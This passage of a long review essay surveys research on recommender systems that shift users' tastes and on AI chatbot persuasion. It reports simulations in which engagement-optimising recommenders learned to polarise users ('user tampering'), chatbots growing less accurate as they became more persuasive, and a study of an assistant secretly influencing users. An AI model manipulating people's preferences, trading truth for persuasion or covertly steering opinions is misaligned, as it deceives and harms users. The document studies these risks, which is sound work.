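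The arithmetic doesn't show whether the user is worse off. The clicks would be the same if the feed had spent three days introducing the user to chess and the user had come to love it. Clicks alone also don't show whether the user's taste changed. The user may always have enjoyed celebrity feuds, and the feed may have detected this in the first three days.

Some tastes lead to more engagement with a recommendation system than others. There may be more posts that satisfy them, or people who hold them may respond more strongly. In simulations by Carroll and colleagues, some tastes lead to more engagement because they make users more predictable.

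Even a system that looks no further than the next click can shift tastes by accident. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, model a taste as a direction in a space of topics, so that a user's liking for an item can range from −1 to 1. Each time the user sees an item, their taste moves:

new taste ∝ old taste + η × (liking for the item) × item

The step size η sets how impressionable the user is, and the sign ∝ means that the result is rescaled to a fixed length. In this model, users' preferences move towards recommended items they already like and away from those they dislike. If η is 0.1 and the user's liking for an item starts at 0.2, showing the item twenty times raises it to about 0.81. A system can therefore get high ratings by repeatedly showing almost any item the user slightly likes, so high ratings would be poor evidence that the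 feed had suited the user's original tastes. Dean and Morgenstern acknowledge that real users also get bored by repetition, but their model doesn't include this.

Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh use the term "user tampering" for a recommender that changes its users' opinions or preferences as part of a strategy to increase their long-term engagement. They simulated a feed of political posts using Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Sparr (2022) explains in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* that Evans and Kasirzadeh assumed that seeing opposing views makes people more polarised, an effect that an earlier experiment had found on social media. The software learned to polarise the simulated users with its early recommendations and then show them posts that suited their more polarised views, because they clicked on those posts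 more reliably.

Sparr's master's thesis is about software deliberately rewarded for polarising or depolarising simulated users. Sparr presents it as a warning about what may become feasible, not as evidence that any platform does this.

### Estimating and penalising preference shifts

Carroll and colleagues propose that companies estimate how a recommender would change people's tastes before releasing it. Engineers would first train a model on records of which posts people saw and which they chose. The model infers each person's tastes from these choices and learns how tastes tend to develop. The engineers would then simulate how the same people would respond to the new recommender. The recommender picks posts, the model predicts the person's choice and their updated tastes, and the cycle repeats.

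The engineers also need something to compare the predicted tastes with. Carroll and colleagues suggest two baselines. One is the tastes people had at the start. The other is the tastes they would have developed if the posts had come from a recommender that chose at random. They call this second path "natural preference shifts", because a random recommender pursues no goal. The new system then trains on a combined objective:

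objective = engagement under actual tastes + a × engagement under initial tastes + b × engagement under natural tastes

All three terms evaluate the same posts, and the designers choose a and b. In effect, the system gets extra reward for posts that would also have appealed to the user as they were at the start, and to the user as they would have become with a random feed.

In the cookery example, suppose that a and b are both 1 and that the user's tastes would not have changed on their own. Cookery posts score 5 on each of the three terms, for a total of 15. Feuds score 6.5 with the user's changed tastes, but with their original tastes the user would have clicked on only 0.3 a day, or 3 in all, so feuds score 3 on each of the other two terms. Their total is 6.5 + 3 + 3 = 12.5, so a system trained on this objective would keep showing cookery posts.

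Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose tastes could point anywhere on a circle. In two regions of the circle, users chose more predictably, which made them more profitable to serve. The table shows the average total scores. A negative score means the posts went against the users' tastes overall.

| System | Actual tastes | Initial tastes | Natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
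| Maximises the next response | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximises long-term engagement, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term system got the most engagement by shifting users' tastes towards one of the predictable regions. With a random recommender, their tastes stayed more varied and tended to drift in the opposite direction. The system that maximised the next response also pushed users towards the same region, though less strongly. With the penalty, the long-term system kept users' tastes much closer to both baselines.

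The penalty reduced the long-term system's engagement by 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company that sells advertising would probably consider it large. The loss was about 14 per cent when the systems trained on the estimated model of users, as they would have to in practice. The good scores in the last two columns show that the method works as designed, but they don't show that users were better off, because the penalised system was trained to maximise those same scores.

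The choice of baseline is easier to dispute than the technique. Nobody uses a random feed, and many people would soon abandon one. Even a random feed would not be neutral, because people write posts to succeed under the existing ranking. An earlier recommender may also have produced the initial tastes. And if someone is trying to give up gambling, a system that rewards staying close to their initial tastes works against them. Dean and Morgenstern's alternative, a mix of recommendations that leaves tastes roughly where they started, has the same problem.

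Carroll and colleagues accept much of this. They don't want a system that stops people's tastes from changing, and they expect their method to flag some harmless changes. They treat shifts close to the baselines as relatively safe and large departures as reasons to investigate. The method is more convincing as a way to identify changes that need investigation than as a definition of what people ought to want.

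### Evidence from people and working platforms

The main objection to all this work is that the users were simulated. Carroll and colleagues used a theory from economics in which people gradually adopt whatever preferences are convenient, and they arranged the simulation so that a system optimising for the long term would act on its incentive to change those preferences. Evans and Kasirzadeh built polarisation into their simulated users, and Dean and Morgenstern built in an attraction to familiar things. In each case the software exploited a tendency that the researchers had put there. The results support the claim that if tastes respond in these ways, a system that maximises long-term engagement can get more of it by changing people. They don't show how far real tastes move, or how often real systems find such strategies.

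D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with hundreds of people for *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. Participants visited a test site, clicked on a news article from a ranked list and could then highlight it, much as they might like or share a post. Their actions changed the ranking that later participants saw. In one version, everyone saw the same ranking, and highlighting an article did not move it further up. In the other, left-wing, centrist and right-wing participants had separate rankings, and highlighted articles rose much faster.

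The second version led people to read more extreme and more polarised news. D'Ignazi and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop. People with extreme views highlight more, so the articles they favour rank higher, and moderates then click on them partly because they are near the top. This can happen without anyone's tastes changing, so a platform can't assume that users who read more extreme material have come to want it. The experiment didn't measure lasting changes in opinion.

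The code X has published contains no clear sign of a system that plans to change its users. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes predictions of what a viewer will do with a post now, not what they will want next month. But someone has to choose how much weight each prediction gets, and Milli and colleagues note that platforms test ranking algorithms on live users to find the ones that keep people coming back. If such a test lasts several weeks, a set of weights that moves people towards easily satisfied tastes could win, even though the formula only uses predictions of immediate responses. By Mick's count, X changed the weight for "not interested" four times between August and December 2026, but it isn't clear from the numbers what X was trying to achieve.

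X's current ranker is also harder to interpret than older ones because its design is based on a language model. X describes it as a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, adapted from xAI's Grok-1 model. It predicts a user's next actions from their history of likes, replies and other actions. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, X removed every hand-designed feature. The published weights show that a predicted reply counts ten times as much as a predicted like, but not why the model predicts that a particular person will reply to a particular post. If the model had learned that someone argues more when tired, that pattern would not appear in the code.

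Publication has also been patchy. Twitter released ranking code in 2023, but CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* pointed out that key parameters and the trained model were missing. Social Media Today reported that the company never updated the code. The August 2026 release was much more complete. In July, Elon Musk, who controls X, had promised to let outside reviewers check that the live system matches the public code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

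Even a complete and verified copy of the code would describe only part of the process, because the rest takes place in the users. According to *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026), X said the August release was meant to let people see whether the platform limits their reach, whether the system is fair and why they see particular posts. None of this would show whether a year on the feed had changed what someone enjoys. To find that out, researchers would have to assign people at random to different rankings for months and then offer everyone the same selection of posts. If the groups chose differently, the rankings had probably changed their tastes.

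## What experiments on social media feeds have found

Nobody seems to have run quite that experiment, but researchers have randomly assigned people to different feeds for weeks or months and then asked them about politics. They usually measure opinions on issues and affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the opposing party. They often measure this hostility by asking people how warmly they feel towards each party, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

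### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and a team of academics ran the largest early experiments during the American presidential election of 2020. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023), Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they wrote.

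*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared users who were given a chronological feed for three months with users who kept the usual algorithm. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reports that on Facebook the chronological feed contained 15 per cent more political content and 69 per cent more content from untrustworthy sources, but 43 per cent fewer uncivil posts. People with the chronological feed also used the platforms less. They spent 37 per cent more time each day than the average American user, compared with 73 per cent more for those with the algorithm. The two groups did not differ significantly in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

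Other experiments in the project gave similar results. When researchers removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, the share of political news fell by more than half and people knew less about the news, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims.

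With so many participants, the researchers would probably have noticed a substantial shift, so the results count against a strong version of Premise 2, in which any large change to a feed soon changes its users' politics. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic team, said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. Three months may have been too short, the platforms may already have influenced people over many years, or people may also have relied on other sources.

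The algorithm in these experiments was also unusual. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed during the chronological-feed experiment to make untrustworthy news less visible around the election. They estimate that such news fell by about 24 per cent as a share of all news views. Their criticism mainly concerns what people saw, but it also limits the finding about attitudes, because for part of the period Guess and colleagues were comparing a chronological feed with an algorithm that Meta had temporarily changed.

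### Turning X's algorithm on and off

All these experiments took something away from people who had probably used an algorithmic feed for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also did the reverse, giving an algorithmic feed to some people who had not been using one. In summer 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological list of posts from accounts they followed. Without X's involvement, the researchers recruited active American users through a polling company, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

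Of the 4,965 people who finished, 76 per cent had used the algorithmic feed before the study and 24 per cent the chronological one. The researchers could therefore test the effects of both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

Turning the algorithm on moved an index of political opinions by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. The index combined people's policy priorities with their views on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and on the war in Ukraine. Turning the algorithm off moved the index by only 0.02, which was indistinguishable from zero. About three times as many people took part in that half of the study, so a reversal of 0.12 would very probably have been detected. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the opposing one.

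The table gives the raw figures for some of the individual measures, in per cent.

| Measure | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose policy priorities important to Republicans | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Called the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
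| Followed a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithmic feed gave much the same answers as people who had used it all along. Only those who stayed on the chronological feed gave different answers.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the different effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off to the accounts people follow. They used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts in each feed for some participants. Conservative posts made up 14.6 per cent of the chronological feed and 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic one, while liberal posts rose only from 32.0 to 33.0 per cent. Posts from news organisations fell from 26.7 to 11.3 per cent, and the share from political activists rose. People who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end, a chronological feed built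 from the accounts they followed would have contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

This would explain why researchers cannot measure what an algorithm has already done by turning it off. Suppose two people joined X in 2019 and both followed an activist whose posts the algorithm had shown them. In 2023, researchers move one of them to the chronological feed. Both still see the activist's posts, so both may still hold the same opinions, including any the activist persuaded them to adopt years ago. Comparing the two would measure only the effect of seven more weeks with the algorithm. The same problem may affect the Meta experiments.

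The evidence for this mechanism is thinner than the evidence for the shift in opinions. Only 2,387 participants let the researchers see whom they followed, and just 556 of these had started on the chronological feed. Nobody in the study turned the algorithm on and later off. Long-standing users of the algorithm kept their follows when they switched to the chronological feed, and Gauthier and colleagues infer from this that new follows last. Opinions might also last regardless of whom people follow.

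A more serious weakness is that the effect appeared only in the smaller group, the 1,206 people who had chosen the chronological feed over X's default algorithmic feed before the experiment began. On average they were slightly older and better educated than the others, and more of them used X for serious news. The result held after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they acknowledge that they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control. People who had rejected the algorithm may react to it more strongly than people who never minded it. Many of them had probably used it before, so the experiment would have turned it back on for them.

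The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The study tested X's feed as it was in 2023, and the company has since replaced its ranking system. The study is still the best evidence for Premise 2 as it applies to feeds, because the researchers tested a feed that a company had built for its own purposes and that millions of people were using. But it is poor evidence of which way X's current feed, or any other company's, might shift people's views.

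### Changing which posts rank highest

Switching between an algorithmic and a chronological feed changes many things at once, including whose posts people see, the topics and the tone. Some of these changes may offset others. For example, Facebook's chronological feed showed people more untrustworthy posts but fewer uncivil ones. Other researchers have therefore kept the algorithm and moved only certain posts within the feed.

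*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on X during the 2024 election campaign. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and sent it to a language model. The model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four counted as polarising. Everyone saw their normal feed for the first three days. For the next seven, the extension pushed polarising posts far down some people's feeds and inserted extra ones into other people's, while control groups kept their normal feed.

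Compared with their respective control groups, people who saw fewer polarising posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on the scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Adding about 11 such posts a day had roughly as large an effect as removing nine-tenths of them. The confidence intervals ran from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming and from 0.17 to 4.79 for the cooling, so either effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. Still, opposite changes to the feed moved people in opposite directions, which makes each result more credible. The effects did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

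The changes also affected people's moods. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer polarising posts rated their anger about 5 points lower out of 100, and people who saw more rated it about 5 points higher. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant differences when they asked about emotions again after the experiment. They also found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, though a study of this size could have missed a modest one.

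The researchers surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, so they don't know how long the warmer or colder feelings lasted. They note that affective polarisation in the United States took about three years to rise by a similar amount. That comparison helps show the size of the effect, but it doesn't mean that a week of reranking would permanently undo three years of change.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer test, partly by inviting other researchers to submit ranking algorithms for a panel of experts to judge. They used a browser extension to change the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American users from September 2024 to February 2025. The 9,386 people in the analysis each had either the normal feeds or one of five new rankers:

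- One moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- One did the same but also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage.
- One replaced political posts with posts that defied party stereotypes, such as a liberal taking a typically conservative position.
- One replaced posts on political and social issues with others that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
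- One added news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics.

On average, the five rankers reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100, partly because people became cooler towards their own side. The ranker that also moved outrage lower in the feed and the one that added news had the largest effects, at just over 0.04 standard deviations each. The estimates for the other three were also reductions, but none was statistically significant individually.

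Stray and colleagues' 1.5 points include cooling towards one's own party as well as warming towards the opposing one, while the 2.1 degrees in the earlier experiment measured only warmth towards the opposing party. The effect on feelings towards opponents was therefore smaller than Stray and colleagues suggest when they call the two results similar. The result is also less secure than it might seem from the number of participants. The researchers tested ten main outcomes. If these were independent and the rankers did nothing, there would still be about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, compared with 16,823 who answered the first, though people dropped out at similar rates in every group. The five rankers' results agreed with each other and with the ten-day experiment, which makes a fluke less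 likely.

With the rankers, people spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. A company that wants to keep its users therefore need not always choose the more divisive feed. However, people reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations. This was mainly due to the ranker that challenged stereotypes and the one that added news. The news ranker was also among the best at reducing hostility. The rankers had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with opponents or support for political violence.

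### Whether small effects add up

All these effects are small by the usual standards. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a bell curve to above about 55 per cent of the group, and a shift of 0.027 would move them to above about 51 per cent. Stray and colleagues cite a review in which other methods of reducing partisan hostility, mostly tried in a single session, reduced it by 5.4 points on average.

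Some writers think the effects matter anyway because feeds reach so many people for so long. Tech Policy Press' *Algorithms shift polarization why does policy still miss the real problem* describes changes of two degrees as modest for one person but substantial across millions over months or years. It adds that 74 per cent of participants in the ten-day experiment noticed no effect on their experience of X, and people who don't notice a change are unlikely to correct for it. Belén Laspra, a philosopher quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), estimates that X has 54 to 55 million adult users in the United States. She points out that journalists and politicians also pass on what they see there to people who don't use it.

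The number of people a feed algorithm influences depends on which users the effect applies to. In the X experiment, turning the algorithm on raised the share of people who called the Trump investigations unacceptable by 5.5 percentage points. Applied to 54 million users, that would be about 3 million people. But the researchers found the effect only among people who started on the chronological feed. If they make up 24 per cent of all users, as they did in the study, the figure falls to about 700,000. The higher figure would be more accurate if the algorithm had already shifted everyone else's views in the same way when they joined, which Gauthier and colleagues suspect but could not observe.

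Large totals can also give a false impression of influence. *What public discourse gets wrong about misinformation online*, from Penn's Computational Social Science Lab, cites Facebook's report that posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election. Those posts made up about 0.004 per cent of what Americans saw in their news feeds.

Multiplying by time is harder to justify. If the X algorithm moved opinions by another 0.12 standard deviations every seven weeks, the average user would shift by almost 0.9 in a year and about 4.5 in five years. That user would then be more conservative than practically everyone in the original group. But in the table above, people who had used the algorithm for years gave answers close to those of people who had used it for seven weeks. This suggests that the effect levels off, though the evidence is weak because the two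 groups contain different kinds of people.

Effects may also fade, as the changes in mood did within days in the reranking experiment. Stray and colleagues have the best evidence of a lasting effect, which they still found after several months, but their rankers were running the whole time. They did not report whether the effect continued after people went back to their normal feeds. Influences may also cancel out. Someone who uses three platforms may encounter three algorithms that influence them in different directions, and friends, television and rival campaigns influence them too.

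Even a temporary effect could matter just before a close election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. But none of these feed experiments has shown an effect on how people vote, and in the X experiment people's party loyalties did not change. In a study that Gauthier and colleagues cite, people paid to leave Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election reported fewer net votes for Trump, but the difference did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Leaving a platform is also a much bigger change than getting a different feed.

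The experiments could understate the influence of feeds because each changed the feed for only a small number of people, so the people who write posts had no reason to write differently. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking by engagement teaches people what kind of message spreads, and so gradually changes what anyone can read. If a senator has learned to write insults because insults rank well, people on a chronological feed see them too, and comparing the two groups would miss that influence. Milli and colleagues make the same point about the chronological-feed experiment on Facebook and Instagram.

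Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, tried to estimate what would happen if everyone's feed changed at once. They fitted a model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022, then simulated a chronological feed for all users. In every simulated month, people spread their attention over more sources and the audiences of different camps overlapped more. The model includes the effects users have on one another, which experiments on individual users miss. But it assumes that politicians and outlets would keep posting the same things, so it leaves out the change that Clementson describes. It also covers only whom people retweet, not what they think.

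To settle the dispute, researchers would need to change the feeds of whole communities for a year or more and keep surveying people after the feeds went back to normal. The large platforms could do this but rarely let outsiders try. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) suggests using open networks such as Bluesky, where anyone can build a feed and offer it to users. Researchers there would not need a company's permission, though people who choose Bluesky may differ from Facebook or X users.

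## AI persuasion in experiments and in everyday use

Unlike a social media feed, which selects from posts people have already written, a chatbot writes its own messages, so it can answer a person's objections and try another argument when the first one fails. To test whether this changes opinions, researchers usually ask people what they think about a political question, have them talk with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side, and then ask them again. A control group talks with a chatbot about something unrelated or has no conversation.

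### The main experiments of 2025

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, paid 76,977 British adults to talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. They raised people's agreement with the chatbot's position by an average of 9.4 points out of 100, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed with it beforehand. A month after talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o, people retained 36 to 42 per cent of the original shift.

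In the British experiments, conversations with GPT-4o were 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and conversations with GPT-4.5 were 52 per cent more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interaction in the United States, but the British experiments were very large, which made an advantage easier to detect.

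Information about the person mattered much less. Giving the models participants' opinions, and in some versions also their age, gender and party, increased the effect by only 0.43 points on average. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from tailoring messages. These findings may not apply to an assistant that someone has used for years, which may have far more information about them than these models had about participants.

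Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots before three national elections. They randomly assigned each participant to talk with a chatbot that supported one of the two main candidates. Participants then rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100. The table gives the difference in ratings between the two groups.

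| Election | People | Gap in points | Gap when the chatbots avoided facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | not tested |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 |

The two chatbots moved people in opposite directions, so each shifted the average participant by less than the gap. People who had opposed the chatbot's candidate moved most. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that in American conversations about policy, the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. This was about four times the effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. The chatbot supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters less, by 1.51 points according to Waldron and 2.3 according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. Vargiu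 and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the American effect remained a month later.

Americans may have been persuaded less because most already had firm views of Harris and Trump. In a related experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, 193 people without strong opinions ended up 22.7 points apart depending on which side their chatbot took. Stated voting intentions changed too, although Lin and colleagues did not observe actual votes. The share of Canadians who said they would vote for Mark Carney was 8.4 percentage points higher after a conversation with a chatbot supporting him than after one with a chatbot supporting his opponent.

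### Facts, true and false

The chatbots in both studies persuaded people largely by giving them a lot of information. As the table shows, the gap fell by more than half in Canada and by 78 per cent in Poland when the chatbots had to avoid facts and evidence. In the British study, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. Telling them to supply facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling them only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out people's own experiences, both worked less well than the instruction only to be persuasive.

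How a model was trained mattered more than its size. A model trained with ten times as much computing power moved people by about 1.6 points more, but two versions of GPT-4o of roughly equal size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most. Using it to choose replies raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older version of GPT-4o. Controlling the largest models therefore gives a government or company less of an advantage in persuasion than one might expect.

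More persuasive chatbots also tended to be less accurate. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims in the British conversations were accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62 per cent when it was instructed to supply facts and 78 per cent under the other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points. It would make 22 checkable claims per conversation, and six or seven of them (nearly 30 per cent) would be inaccurate, compared with about one in an average conversation.

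The inaccurate claims seem to be a by-product of the attempt to persuade rather than the reason it works. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author on both studies, suspects that a chatbot pushed to produce more and more facts runs out of true ones. He adds that accurate claims can still mislead by leaving things out. In all three elections that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots supporting the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to stick to facts.

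Supplying facts does not help every model equally. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested the same instruction to supply information in an American experiment. They found that it made models no more persuasive overall than a plain instruction did, and that it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. When a model has many facts, its persuasiveness may therefore depend on how it presents them.

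### Chatbots against human persuaders

Chen and colleagues also compared four models from 2025 with short campaign videos featuring human advocates. Conversations with the models raised support for letting immigrants without legal status pay in-state college tuition by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video. The conversations raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video, though the video figure came from an earlier study. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effects.

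The comparison shows that chatbots can outperform a typical advertisement, but it does not show that they argue better than people. The chatbots wrote 614 words in a typical conversation, whereas a speaker says about 75 to 150 words in a 30- to 60-second video, and viewers could not reply.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by having both people and AI hold live written conversations with British participants about ten policy questions. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The best performers could win prizes of up to £1,000, except among the ordinary members of the public, whose bonus was £10.

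| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They used more facts afterwards but became only 1 point more persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance. AI still led by 4.1 points.

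AI lost this lead when the researchers limited it to roughly the coached debaters' speed and message length. Without these limits, it wrote 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The limits reduced the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. AI seems to win by delivering more arguments in the time available, and the experiment gives little reason to think that each argument is better.

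The speed and volume of claims also make them hard to check. Participants who had read a larger share of false claims were about as likely as others to think their partner had lied. In this study, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

Among people the researchers surveyed again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. A single conversation years before an election would therefore probably matter little, but one in the final week might matter more. The experiment also involved strangers exchanging text, and a friend or a doorstep canvasser might do better.

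### From opinions to actions

People can agree that a cause is good and still do nothing about it. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether a chatbot could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, some participants talked with a chatbot that encouraged them to sign, while a control group talked with one about a neutral topic. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation.

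The chatbots increased petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, after conversations of about seven minutes. In the first experiment, people also gave slightly more of a bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition. In a test of effort, people could raise money by clicking on a screen up to 100 times. Those who had talked with the persuasive chatbot made only 2.3 more clicks, and the difference was no longer significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

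Effects on opinions did not predict effects on actions. In the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05 across 15 combinations of models and conversations (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). In the second, it was 0.18 across eight strategies. Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, while a strategy that combined all the others raised it by 23.7.

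With only 15 and eight data points to compare, the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation. All eight strategies also raised signing by fairly similar amounts, which left little variation in which to detect one. The more useful finding may be that opinions shifted mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who did. A chatbot can therefore change people's behaviour without changing their opinions, for example by suggesting that they act now on a view they already hold.

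The donation experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence. When the researchers gave participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. Signing a petition or giving away a few pence is also a small commitment, so these results provide little evidence about whether a chatbot could get people to change their diet or refuse a vaccine.

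### Correcting false beliefs

Persuasion can leave people better informed. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 then answered that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. According to a review cited in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), such conversations reduced belief by 0.45 standard deviations on average across nine trials.

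The arguments seem to have mattered more than any authority people attribute to AI. Waldron describes an experiment in which the chatbot persuaded people even when they thought they were talking to a human expert. People could examine and dispute the chatbot's claims, so this is closer to rational persuasion than to manipulation. But the same ability can do harm, because researchers have also used chatbots to increase belief in conspiracy theories.

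People are harder to persuade when they think the chatbot is politically biased against them. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about a belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from sources favouring the opposing party. The strongest version of the warning also showed a photo of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

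Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28 per cent less, with the strongest warning. People who had read that warning wrote more and argued more. Most of the persuasive effect remained, but in this experiment the warning made people less likely to give up a mistaken belief. If politicians routinely accuse chatbots of bias, their supporters may become harder to correct as well as harder to mislead.

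### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In nearly all these experiments, researchers chose a subject and paid people to discuss it. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants in the election experiments also knew the AI would try to persuade them. An assistant that secretly tried to influence its users would have to wait for them to raise a suitable subject, or risk making them suspicious by raising it itself.

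Velez and colleagues tested this by building their own assistant, with web search, voice and other features of commercial products. They recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks so that they could become familiar with it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks, from August to late September 2026:

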